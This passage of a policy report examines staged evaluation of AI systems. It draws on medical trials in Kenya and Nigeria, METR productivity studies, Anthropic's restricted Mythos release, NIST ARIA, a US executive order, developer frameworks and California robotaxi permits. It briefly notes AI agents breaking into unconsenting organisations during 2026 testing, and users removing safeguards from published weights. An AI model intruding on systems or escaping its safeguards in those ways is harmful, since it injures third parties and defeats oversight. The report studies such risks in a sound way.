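An evaluator who relied on the benchmarks would probably have overestimated how much these models could help a beginner. The result should not reassure anyone about models released since, or about a determined person who spends longer than eight weeks. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, so even the most realistic trial of this kind, like the benchmarks, has to infer the harm from success at something safer.

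### Developers who would not work without AI

In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most programmers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best coding models in early 2025.

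The programmers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. A developer relying on a satisfaction survey would have concluded that AI saved time.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most, and METR believes the true speed-up was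 larger.

People convinced that a drug works might similarly refuse to join a trial in which they could receive a placebo. For AI trials, this problem is likely to get worse. In a later report, METR (2026) notes that trials could become more expensive as doing tasks without AI takes more extra work. A developer who wants a comparison group may therefore need to run the trial early, before users depend on the product.

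The programmers bore little risk, since METR paid them and other project members usually reviewed their code. Patients would bear more, which is one reason to start with shadow mode in medicine.

### Shadow mode

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, treat most of its patients. As an officer types notes on a patient, the tool sends the notes to a language model and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possibly serious mistake, and the officer has to acknowledge the warning before continuing.

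In January 2025, Penda gave the tool to half of its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the rest, logging the warnings without showing them (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

The log gave Penda a baseline. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left the problem uncorrected only slightly less often than clinicians who never saw them. Penda's staff reviewed the warnings and found most of them sound, so the trouble was that clinicians were ignoring them. Managers then coached the clinicians, who began to correct more of the problems. Neither a benchmark nor shadow mode alone would have shown that clinicians were ignoring the warnings, because both evaluate only the model's output.

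Shadow mode carries little medical risk because patients get the same care they would have had anyway. Their records still pass through another system, which creates a privacy risk. Patients can also bear risks that the operator could have prevented, for example if the tool spots a dangerous prescription and nobody reads the logged warning until a month later.

A study in Nigeria shows how to test health workers' response to AI advice without exposing patients to the results. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers at two clinics examine patients and write a care plan. The workers then saw a language model's comments and could revise the plan. Neither version affected treatment, because a physician re-examined every patient and decided on their care. The physician later compared the two plans without knowing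 which one had AI help. The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025.

The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the plans written with AI. But the physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection gave mixed results.

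The physicians could notice things that the health workers had missed and never wrote down. That made the health workers' plans look worse, but it affected both versions equally, so it does not explain the lack of improvement. A more likely explanation is that a model can make a plan more consistent with the notes even when the notes leave out something important. This is a reason for caution when judging a medical AI by reading records.

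### Supervised pilots in Kenya

Penda moved towards live use in steps. Its staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of the tool and found no harmful advice, though by the rule of three, that result is compatible with harmful advice in up to about 3% of cases. Staff then tried to break the new version before clinicians used it, and after the launch they investigated any case in which a patient came to harm. Live use also showed that warnings arrived too slowly to be useful when many clinicians were online at once, and Penda had to rewrite part of the software.

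The pilot used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated a random sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had seen the tool's advice. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. This is good evidence that the system helped in the field, but OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and the doctors judged only written records, which were misleading in Nigeria. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

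A randomised trial at Penda began four days after the pilot ended and measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool again ran on GPT-4o, this time a May 2025 release. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit, though a small effect remains possible and a large one is unlikely.

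The tool again improved the records. Reviewers were more likely to consider the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. A better plan may not change how patients are doing after two weeks if most would have recovered anyway.

An average over thousands of mostly minor illnesses can also hide a few patients who benefited greatly. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound when she listened to a baby's heart. She said she would have missed the sign on any other day and credited AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. One case cannot show how often the tool helps in this way or how often it misleads clinicians.

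A clinician who can overrule the model protects patients only if they can tell good advice from bad, and this is a weak point in supervised pilots. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They considered the clinician's decision to follow or disregard the advice justified in only 28% of cases. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

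### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 selected organisations rather than releasing it to the public. The programme, called Project Glasswing, let them look for flaws in their own code. The company's reason was to give the software industry time to prepare, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

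By 2 June, those partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 has safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological topics. Selected partners got a sibling model, Claude Mythos 5, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as not designed to be safe for general use.

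The restricted release provided strong evidence of the model's ability. In the medical trials, much of the models' performance disappeared when people used them, but Mythos Preview found serious flaws in software that people depend on. It probably helped that its partners were security specialists working on a problem they understood. The count of flaws does not show how many the partners had repaired by June, or how much the model added, since no comparison group searched the same code with equal effort and older tools.

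The programme could provide much less evidence about whether Fable 5 was safe to release. Anthropic had chosen the partners because it trusted them, and they wanted to protect their own software, so they had little reason to use the model as a criminal would. The test article also differed, since the public received a new model whose safety depended on safeguards the partners had not been testing. Evidence about those safeguards had to come mainly from red-team trials.

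Nine weeks of careful use by 50 organisations should therefore not count as a successful pilot for the public release, which was open to everyone and had new safeguards. The better argument for the restriction is that it gave defenders a head start, which would have been worth having even if Anthropic had learned nothing from the restricted release.

### Consent and recall

A patient in a device trial can read about the risks and refuse. Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from every patient or guardian before the consultation. The earlier Penda pilot instead used records of patients who had signed the clinics' general form, which allows research on anonymised data, and an ethics committee decided that no further consent was necessary. About 22% of the eligible visits had no such agreement, and Korom and colleagues left them out of the analysis. But Penda had assigned the tool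 to clinicians, not to patients, so some of those patients would have received care influenced by it anyway.

A user's consent does not cover harm to other people. If a company agrees to test a hacking model and an employee misuses it, the victims may be customers of another business who have never heard of the trial. The organisations that AI agents broke into during testing in 2026 had not agreed to take part. An implant seldom injures anyone except the patient who has it, so the ethics of device trials only partly address this problem. A developer can restrict what the system can reach and compensate people it injures, but cannot get consent from everyone the system might affect.

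Limited deployment also depends on being able to stop it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within minutes, while recalling an implant may mean another operation. Switching the model off prevents further thefts or wrong diagnoses, but does not undo those that have already happened.

The developer loses this option if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Users can keep copies, share them and train them further to remove the safeguards. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. The last reversible stage is therefore the one before publication. A pilot on the developer's own computers can still be useful, though it provides little evidence about versions that other people later modify.

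### Rare harms and outdated models

In the Penda trial, 33 patients died or had to go to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these cases to the AI. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 1,560 for serious harm caused by the tool. Penda's clinics record more than 1,000 visits a day, so a rate just below this limit, which would be consistent with the trial, could mean serious harm to more than 200 patients a year.

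Even that limit is somewhat optimistic. The rule assumes independent cases, but the patients in the AI group shared 52 clinicians. It also assumes that reviewers can recognise harm from bad advice and that the harm appears within 14 days. Agweyu and colleagues state that their trial was too small to detect rare harms, and that measuring modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. They and their partners decided not to extend the trial.

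A larger trial would also take longer, and the model would be older by the end. The last patients joined the Penda trial in July 2025, and NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) gives the publication date as 26 June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 between those dates. Nine weeks after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic was selling a model of the same class.

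*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version for the length of a trial, because an update halfway through would leave researchers unsure what they had measured. By the time the trial ends, however, few people may still use that version. Device makers can argue that a changed product is equivalent to the one tested, but this is harder to argue for an AI model because a new version is meant to behave differently.

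Some findings should still hold when the model is replaced. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms, and busy clinicians will keep dismissing warnings, whichever model is used. A newer model might handle these problems better by asking more questions, and a small trial could test that change without repeating the whole study.

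## Staged testing schemes already in use for AI

Several organisations already test AI in stages. Four examples are a NIST pilot, a US presidential order about hacking ability, the safety frameworks of AI developers, and California's permits for self-driving cars. They differ in what starts each stage, who decides whether a system moves on, what a pass permits and what happens after a failure.

### NIST's pilot: three levels without gates

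The meal-planning chatbot described earlier was part of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST used three tasks: planning meals, recommending trips, and discussing a television series without giving away the plot.

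The tasks in the draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) stand in for more serious ones. In one, a plot twist substitutes for privileged information such as how to obtain dangerous biological materials. A chatbot breaks the rules if it reveals a spoiler or withholds something the user is allowed to know, so one that refuses to discuss television at all would fail. The pilot had no task with dangerous information, so it can't show whether a chatbot that keeps a plot twist secret would also keep a recipe for a toxin secret.

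Each application went through model testing with scripted prompts, red teaming, and field testing by people with ordinary requests. Schwartz and colleagues required every application to undergo all three levels, whatever its results, so there were no gates between them. Trained annotators judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. Nobody used the scores to decide whether a product could go on sale. Developers with bad scores received data to study. The rules barred participants from promoting their involvement or making claims about performance, so developers could not advertise good scores.

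ARIA is more useful as an experiment because it has no gates. NIST could see how an application that did badly on scripted prompts later performed with people, whereas a drug company follows up only the candidates that passed its screen.

NIST published example risk scores for three applications. The scale runs to 10, and higher scores mean more risk:

| Testing level | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
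|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application doing a different task, so the table does not show that the travel application is safer than the meal planner.

Within a column, the results differ between test levels. The travel application's score was four times as high under attack as on scripted prompts. The meal planner did worst on the scripted prompts and best with ordinary users. If NIST had required applications to pass model testing before further tests, it might have rejected the meal planner before finding out that people had less trouble with it.

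Some of the disagreement comes from how NIST calculated the scores. Model testing used only the annotators' judgements, while the other two levels gave equal weight to annotators and testers. If only the annotators' judgements are counted, the travel application scores 0.72, 3.52 and 3.06, and the meal planner 6.30, 3.74 and 3.56, so both keep the same pattern. For the television application, the level with the worst score changes from field testing to red teaming. Its field testers rated it 5.00, while the annotators rated it 3.58. For the other two applications, the field testers were more favourable than the annotators.

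The model testing scores also rest on only three prompts about television, five about travel and eight about meals. One of the meal prompts was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", which few field testers are likely to have made. A few awkward prompts could explain why the meal planner scored so badly at this level.

In all three examples, the application's overall score equals its worst score at any level (2.88, 4.29 and 6.30), so good behaviour with ordinary users cannot cancel out a failure under attack. This also means that eight prompts determined the meal planner's overall score.

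The annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules in 111 (about 15%) of the 741 uncalibrated judgements that reached that question. A scheme with gates would need a policy for such cases, since passing them all could let harmful systems through and failing them all could hold back good ones.

NIST has since started a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

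### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a sequence that a developer can choose to follow:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a threshold set by the government.
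3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners" that it has chosen with the government's help, an arrangement similar to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

A model that scores above the benchmark's threshold goes on to the next stage for a closer look, and one that scores below it leaves the scheme. A false pass would therefore be a capable model that scored below the threshold, perhaps because the testers had too little time or used poor prompts. The government would then have no reason under the scheme to ask for the 30 days.

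The order does not state what happens if officials find something alarming during those 30 days, and it specifies that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Under the published text, the review therefore ends when the time runs out, whether or not the evidence is reassuring. By contrast, a device company that finds a toxic residue in its product has to deal with it before the evaluation can conclude that the risk is acceptable.

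The framework that the order told officials to design with developers may contain more detailed rules. Officials finished it by the August deadline, but the White House has not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described its contents based on accounts from people briefed at a White House meeting. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employee access.

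Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, for the same reason that FDA prefers devices to be tested in their final finished form. But a developer planning to launch within weeks has little time to fix a serious problem and strong commercial reasons to play it down.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this leaves out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. The United States could not compel a Chinese company to take part in a review anyway. But for American open models the exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most when the developer cannot recall the model afterwards.

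Some makers of open models are also unhappy about being left out of review. They told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that the government had examined.

### Secrecy and who marks the test

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed tests of offensive hacking could help criminals evaluate or improve their own systems. Secrecy also protects the test, because models are less likely to see the answers in training if the benchmark never leaves a government network. Models had seen some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified this way.

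This argument applies to the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but much less to the procedure, such as who reviews a model, what a developer can do if it disagrees, and how officials choose trusted partners. Five Democratic senators asked about several of these points on 3 August and suggested that the administration put anything sensitive in a classified annex. In a later letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than two dozen groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked for publication but accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

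In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its reply on 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). The government argues that releasing the records could gravely damage national security.

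The government's list of withheld records also provides some evidence that the scheme is in use. It includes 28 records, mostly emails, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The records date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists. That may justify withholding the names, but it doesn't explain why the criteria for choosing partners should be secret.

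Even if everything were public, the Director of the NSA would still, under the order, both help set the threshold and judge whether a model crosses it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory serve as independent assessors, with cleared agencies still making the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

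Medical devices separate these roles more clearly. ISO's committees write the test standard, a laboratory runs the test, and FDA decides about the device. FDA can also disagree with the standard, as it did when it declined to recognise ISO's clause on estimating risk. This separation doesn't guarantee good results. In the tubing study, 20 of 52 laboratories missed the PVC, but outsiders could discover that error because they had the standard and could buy the tubing. Nobody outside the government can repeat the NSA's test, so the nearest substitute would be an independent assessor with a security clearance. Liu accepts that this would take time and money.

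### How voluntary is the review?

The administration argues that the scheme should be voluntary because formal rules could not keep up. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it completed the process, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He prefers a flexible structure in which industry and government share information and adapt when something goes wrong.

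He has a point about test details, because a hacking benchmark from early 2025 would be nearly useless now. ISO has had similar trouble with medical devices, which change much more slowly, and its cell test standard still contains an error in the range for the detergent control. But a law can require a test before release and leave the test's content to an agency that updates it. The European medical device rules work roughly this way.

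The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that some risky models could escape review under a voluntary scheme if major developers decline to take part or officials define covered models too narrowly. Thirty days may also be too short to find the problems.

Other critics doubt that developers are free to refuse. Campus Technology lists the government's sources of leverage, including procurement, research funding and export controls. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favours lighter regulation, told Nolan much the same. The Congressional Research Service gives a concrete reason for suspicion, noting that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access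 to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

These criticisms are compatible, because a scheme can be too weak to guarantee that every dangerous model gets tested and still give officials a great deal of informal power over the companies that take part. With a formal gate, a developer would at least know what it had failed and how to appeal. The senators asked what appeal or remediation process developers would have, and the public still does not know whether there is one.

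### Developers' own frameworks

Companies that build the most capable models also set rules for themselves, in what are called frontier AI frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the parts these frameworks share in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer identifies a severe risk, sets a capability threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards if it has. Every member of the forum has published such a framework.

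The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes.

OpenAI begins with automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each test has an indicator score suggesting that a model may have reached a threshold, and results above that score can lead to "deep dives", which may include expert red teaming, laboratory studies with human participants or work by outside evaluators. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI can deploy a model that reaches the High threshold once it has adequate safeguards, but a model that reaches the Critical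 threshold also needs them during development.

The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a similar sequence. Anthropic first did a quick preliminary assessment to check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had studied in full. One sign was a fourfold increase in effective computing power for training, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. If the model was notably more capable, it went through a comprehensive assessment, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards it needed.

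The third version, from February 2026, puts more weight on published risk reports. Every few months, Anthropic uses these to describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and what it has done about that risk. The company also dropped its promise to unilaterally hold back any model whose safeguards were not ready. It now separates the steps it will take regardless of what competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

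| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts closer study | Automated scores above an indicator | Regular risk reports, and new models that change the picture |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Company leadership |
| What follows when a model crosses a threshold | Safeguards before deployment, or earlier at the Critical level | Safeguards, and a published argument about the remaining risk |
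| How competitors affect the rules | OpenAI may relax a requirement if a rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards | Some measures are recommendations for the industry, not promises by Anthropic |

OpenAI's design suits a quick automated screen because a high score leads to investigation rather than immediate rejection. The company can set the threshold low and accept many false alarms, since each one requires only some extra study. A false pass is worse because the model may then never get a deep dive. The sensitivity of the automated tests therefore matters more than their specificity, and poor elicitation could cause a false pass by understating what the model can do.

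Anthropic's approach depends less on a single score, and experts can weigh several kinds of evidence, much as the biological evaluation of a device combines chemistry, cell tests and older data. But outside readers may find it harder to predict what result would make the company stop. A fixed threshold is easier to check, if the company keeps to it.

Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution after tests of biological risk gave unclear results, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent in July. Both companies treated an inconclusive result as they would a failure. This is a sensible way to use a weak test, provided the added safeguards work.

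The provisions about competitors have no good parallel in device regulation. A manufacturer cannot justify a toxic catheter by pointing out that a competitor sells one. OpenAI reasons that holding back may do little good if the same danger already exists elsewhere, and its framework requires it to publicly acknowledge any change it makes on these grounds. Even if the argument is right in a particular case, OpenAI also stands to gain from a faster release, and it doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

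### California's permits for self-driving cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides when self-driving cars may move from one stage to the next. It has issued permits for testing them with a human driver since 2014. Rules that took effect in April 2018 added a permit for testing without a driver and another for deployment, which lets the public use the cars.

A company must apply for each stage. In the first, a trained employee sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary, and the company reports these takeovers every year. To test without a driver, the company must certify that the car can operate safely on its own in a stated area and under stated conditions. It also needs a communication link with the car and a plan for dealing with the police. To deploy the cars, it must certify that it has concluded from its testing that they are safe for public roads. A separate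 state body, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

Driving without the right permit is illegal, but the evidence behind the permits comes largely from the company, and the 2018 rules set no minimum distance for testing. In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

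If a car completes 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its serious-crash rate at about one per 16,700 miles. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death. A 50,000-mile minimum can therefore catch a car that drives badly every day, but it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes, which have to be monitored after deployment.

The company Cruise went through all the stages. It received a permit for driverless testing in October 2020 and one for deployment in September 2021. In August 2023 the Utilities Commission allowed it to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October that year, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still struck her. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

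The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The agency said Cruise had first shown it video of the crash but not of the dragging. Cruise said officials had seen the whole recording.

Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the suspension sent it back to the first stage instead of removing it from the road. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

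Earlier tests had not prevented this failure, but the agency could respond quickly. It knew which company held the permits, it could withdraw them, and the scheme had an earlier stage to which Cruise could return. None of the other three schemes gives an outside authority all of these powers under published rules.

Permits like those for testing self-driving cars would be difficult to adapt to a general-purpose AI model, because its developer cannot list its uses the way a car company can list streets and weather. A human driver can also take control of a test car, whereas a chatbot's user may not notice bad advice in time to correct it. The approach would be easier to apply to a hospital tool or an agent that handles refunds, because the operator can define the job and keep a person in charge until the tool has been shown to work reliably with less supervision.

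### What the law requires of developers' tests

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. This includes documented adversarial testing, the legal term for much of what others call red teaming. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act does not require approval before each release or a fixed score.

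California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will similarly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

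Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own published framework can face a civil penalty. But the developer chooses the thresholds, and a vague framework gives it less to violate than a precise one. ISO 10993 also leaves manufacturers many choices, but a regulator can reject a device if it finds the manufacturer's reasons inadequate. Under SB 53, a developer can release its model before anyone reviews its reasons.

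## Designing stages so that a benchmark result is not read as certification

People can treat a test result as a certificate even if no law gives it that status. Suppose a laboratory finds that an extract of a printed plastic reduced the viability of mouse cells by less than 30% over 24 hours. The manufacturer writes "passed ISO 10993-5" on its data sheet. A reseller shortens that to "biocompatible", and a clinic takes the word to mean that anything it prints from the plastic will be safe for patients.

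Each party in this chain repeats the result and leaves out some of the conditions that gave it meaning, and none of them has to lie to do so. The clinic may be comparing 20 plastics and has no time to read 20 laboratory reports, so it looks for a simple signal. The reseller gains by supplying one, because a product with a list of conditions looks worse than a rival's product with a plain label.

### Materials sold as "ISO 10993 certified"

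This happens with real materials. TriMech's *Biocompatible 3D Printing Explained* (2021), an article from a 3D printer reseller, says a flexible resin "boasts the ISO 10993 Certifications". TriMech also says that materials with this certification are suitable for direct contact with patients and for custom implants.

ISO publishes standards but does not certify products, and FDA does not clear or approve individual materials. Processing matters in 3D printing because a dental clinic may wash and cure the resin itself. If the clinic cuts the curing short, unreacted chemicals can remain in the finished part, even if the resin tested well.

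The makers of these resins do publish conditions. Formlabs' *Certifications and standards (medical devices and biocompatible applications)* lists the kind and duration of body contact for each of the company's resins. Those details are easy to lose when others describe the products. All3DP, a 3D printing magazine, describes Formlabs' resin for denture teeth as "certified biocompatible per ISO 10993". It then names the harms the laboratory tested for, but a reader may remember only "certified biocompatible".

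Rogers, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wanted to print laboratory dishes for growing reproductive cells. In *Dental resins used in 3D printing technologies release ovo-toxic leachates*, they first tested two Formlabs dental resins, chosen partly for their "ISO-certification as biocompatible", on mouse egg cells. Every egg cell in dishes made of one resin, Dental LT, quickly degenerated. Most egg cells survived in the other resin after the researchers treated its surface with oxygen plasma, but 57% of those they examined had abnormal chromosomes, compared with 19% in ordinary polystyrene dishes.

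The researchers traced much of the damage from Dental LT to a light stabiliser that leached out of the plastic. The experiment shows how little the label covers, but it is not evidence that the resins have harmed patients, because manufacturers sell them for retainers and surgical guides, not for dishes that hold egg cells overnight. Rogers and colleagues sensibly used the label to draw up a shortlist, then ran a test suited to their own purpose.

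### A government test as a seal

The US government's voluntary tests of advanced AI models could also be read as certification. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) predicted in August that banks and other regulated companies "could soon" treat the tests as something close to a seal of inspection. This was a forecast, not a report of what banks were doing, but the incentive is plausible, since a bank that has to justify its choice of supplier would find it convenient to cite a federal test.

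The bank could not have known what the seal meant, because the framework was unpublished. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House had also not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would begin using the framework.

The public details of the government's tests already show that they are a poor certification for a bank's purposes. A bank mostly needs to know whether a model will leak customers' data or give them wrong answers, but the government tests for hacking ability. Its review also ends within 30 days whatever officials find, so a model could truthfully be described as "reviewed by the federal government" even if it alarmed everyone who tested it.

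Ordinary benchmarks already have this kind of influence. Weidinger and colleagues note that they appear in marketing material, procurement guidelines and policy debates, although they cannot provide assurance of how a system will perform in other settings or for other user groups.

### What the testers' disclaimers achieve

Some testers try to keep their results from being read as certification by stating that their tests certify nothing. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. It says the tests have only "negative predictive power", so a bad result is evidence of a problem, but a good one does not mean that the model is safe.

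MLCommons also wants people to use the results, so it condenses them into five grades from Poor to Excellent. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons says the aim is a grade that "a nonexpert can actually understand". That is reasonable, but nonexperts are also the least likely to fill in the conditions that a grade leaves out.

A chatbot earns the middle grade, "Good", by giving between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference system. If, hypothetically, the reference system broke the rules in 2% of its responses, "Good" would cover 1% to 3%. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains the grade as the "minimum acceptable level of safety", but MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* calls it a "competitive level of safety". The first wording sounds like a verdict that the chatbot is safe enough,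 which seems to conflict with the disclaimer, while the second only compares the chatbot with other products.

MLCommons lets a vendor advertise an official result by linking to the MLCommons website or by stating the top-level grade. Customers can find the disclaimer by following the link, but those who see only "Good" in a brochure probably won't look for it.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) began with a list of problems that the developers of an earlier version of the benchmark thought would give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on solving these problems for AILuminate, and they kept finding new ones.

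NIST has gone further with ARIA, its three-level pilot. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the evaluation plan emphasises that ARIA is not a certification programme. Mark Przybocki, a NIST official, told the outlet that a single number is often insufficient to describe how well an AI system performs. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) states that NIST does not define measurement thresholds. Developers therefore have no NIST pass mark that they can claim to have met.

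The pilot's rule against advertising is stronger than any disclaimer because it stops participants from sending the short message at all. But it also keeps useful information from buyers, and it binds only participants. In September 2026, NIST published a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations. A company that follows the manual outside the pilot isn't bound by the rule, and may well want to tell customers that it used NIST's method.

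An experiment could test whether a disclaimer changes what buyers conclude. Researchers could show one group of purchasing managers a grade, a second group the grade with a disclaimer, and a third group a sentence stating the largest harm rate compatible with the result. They could then ask each group how many harmful answers to expect in 100,000 conversations. Without such evidence, testers should assume that many people will see only the grade, and should design the stages so that this does little damage.

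### Stating what each stage supports

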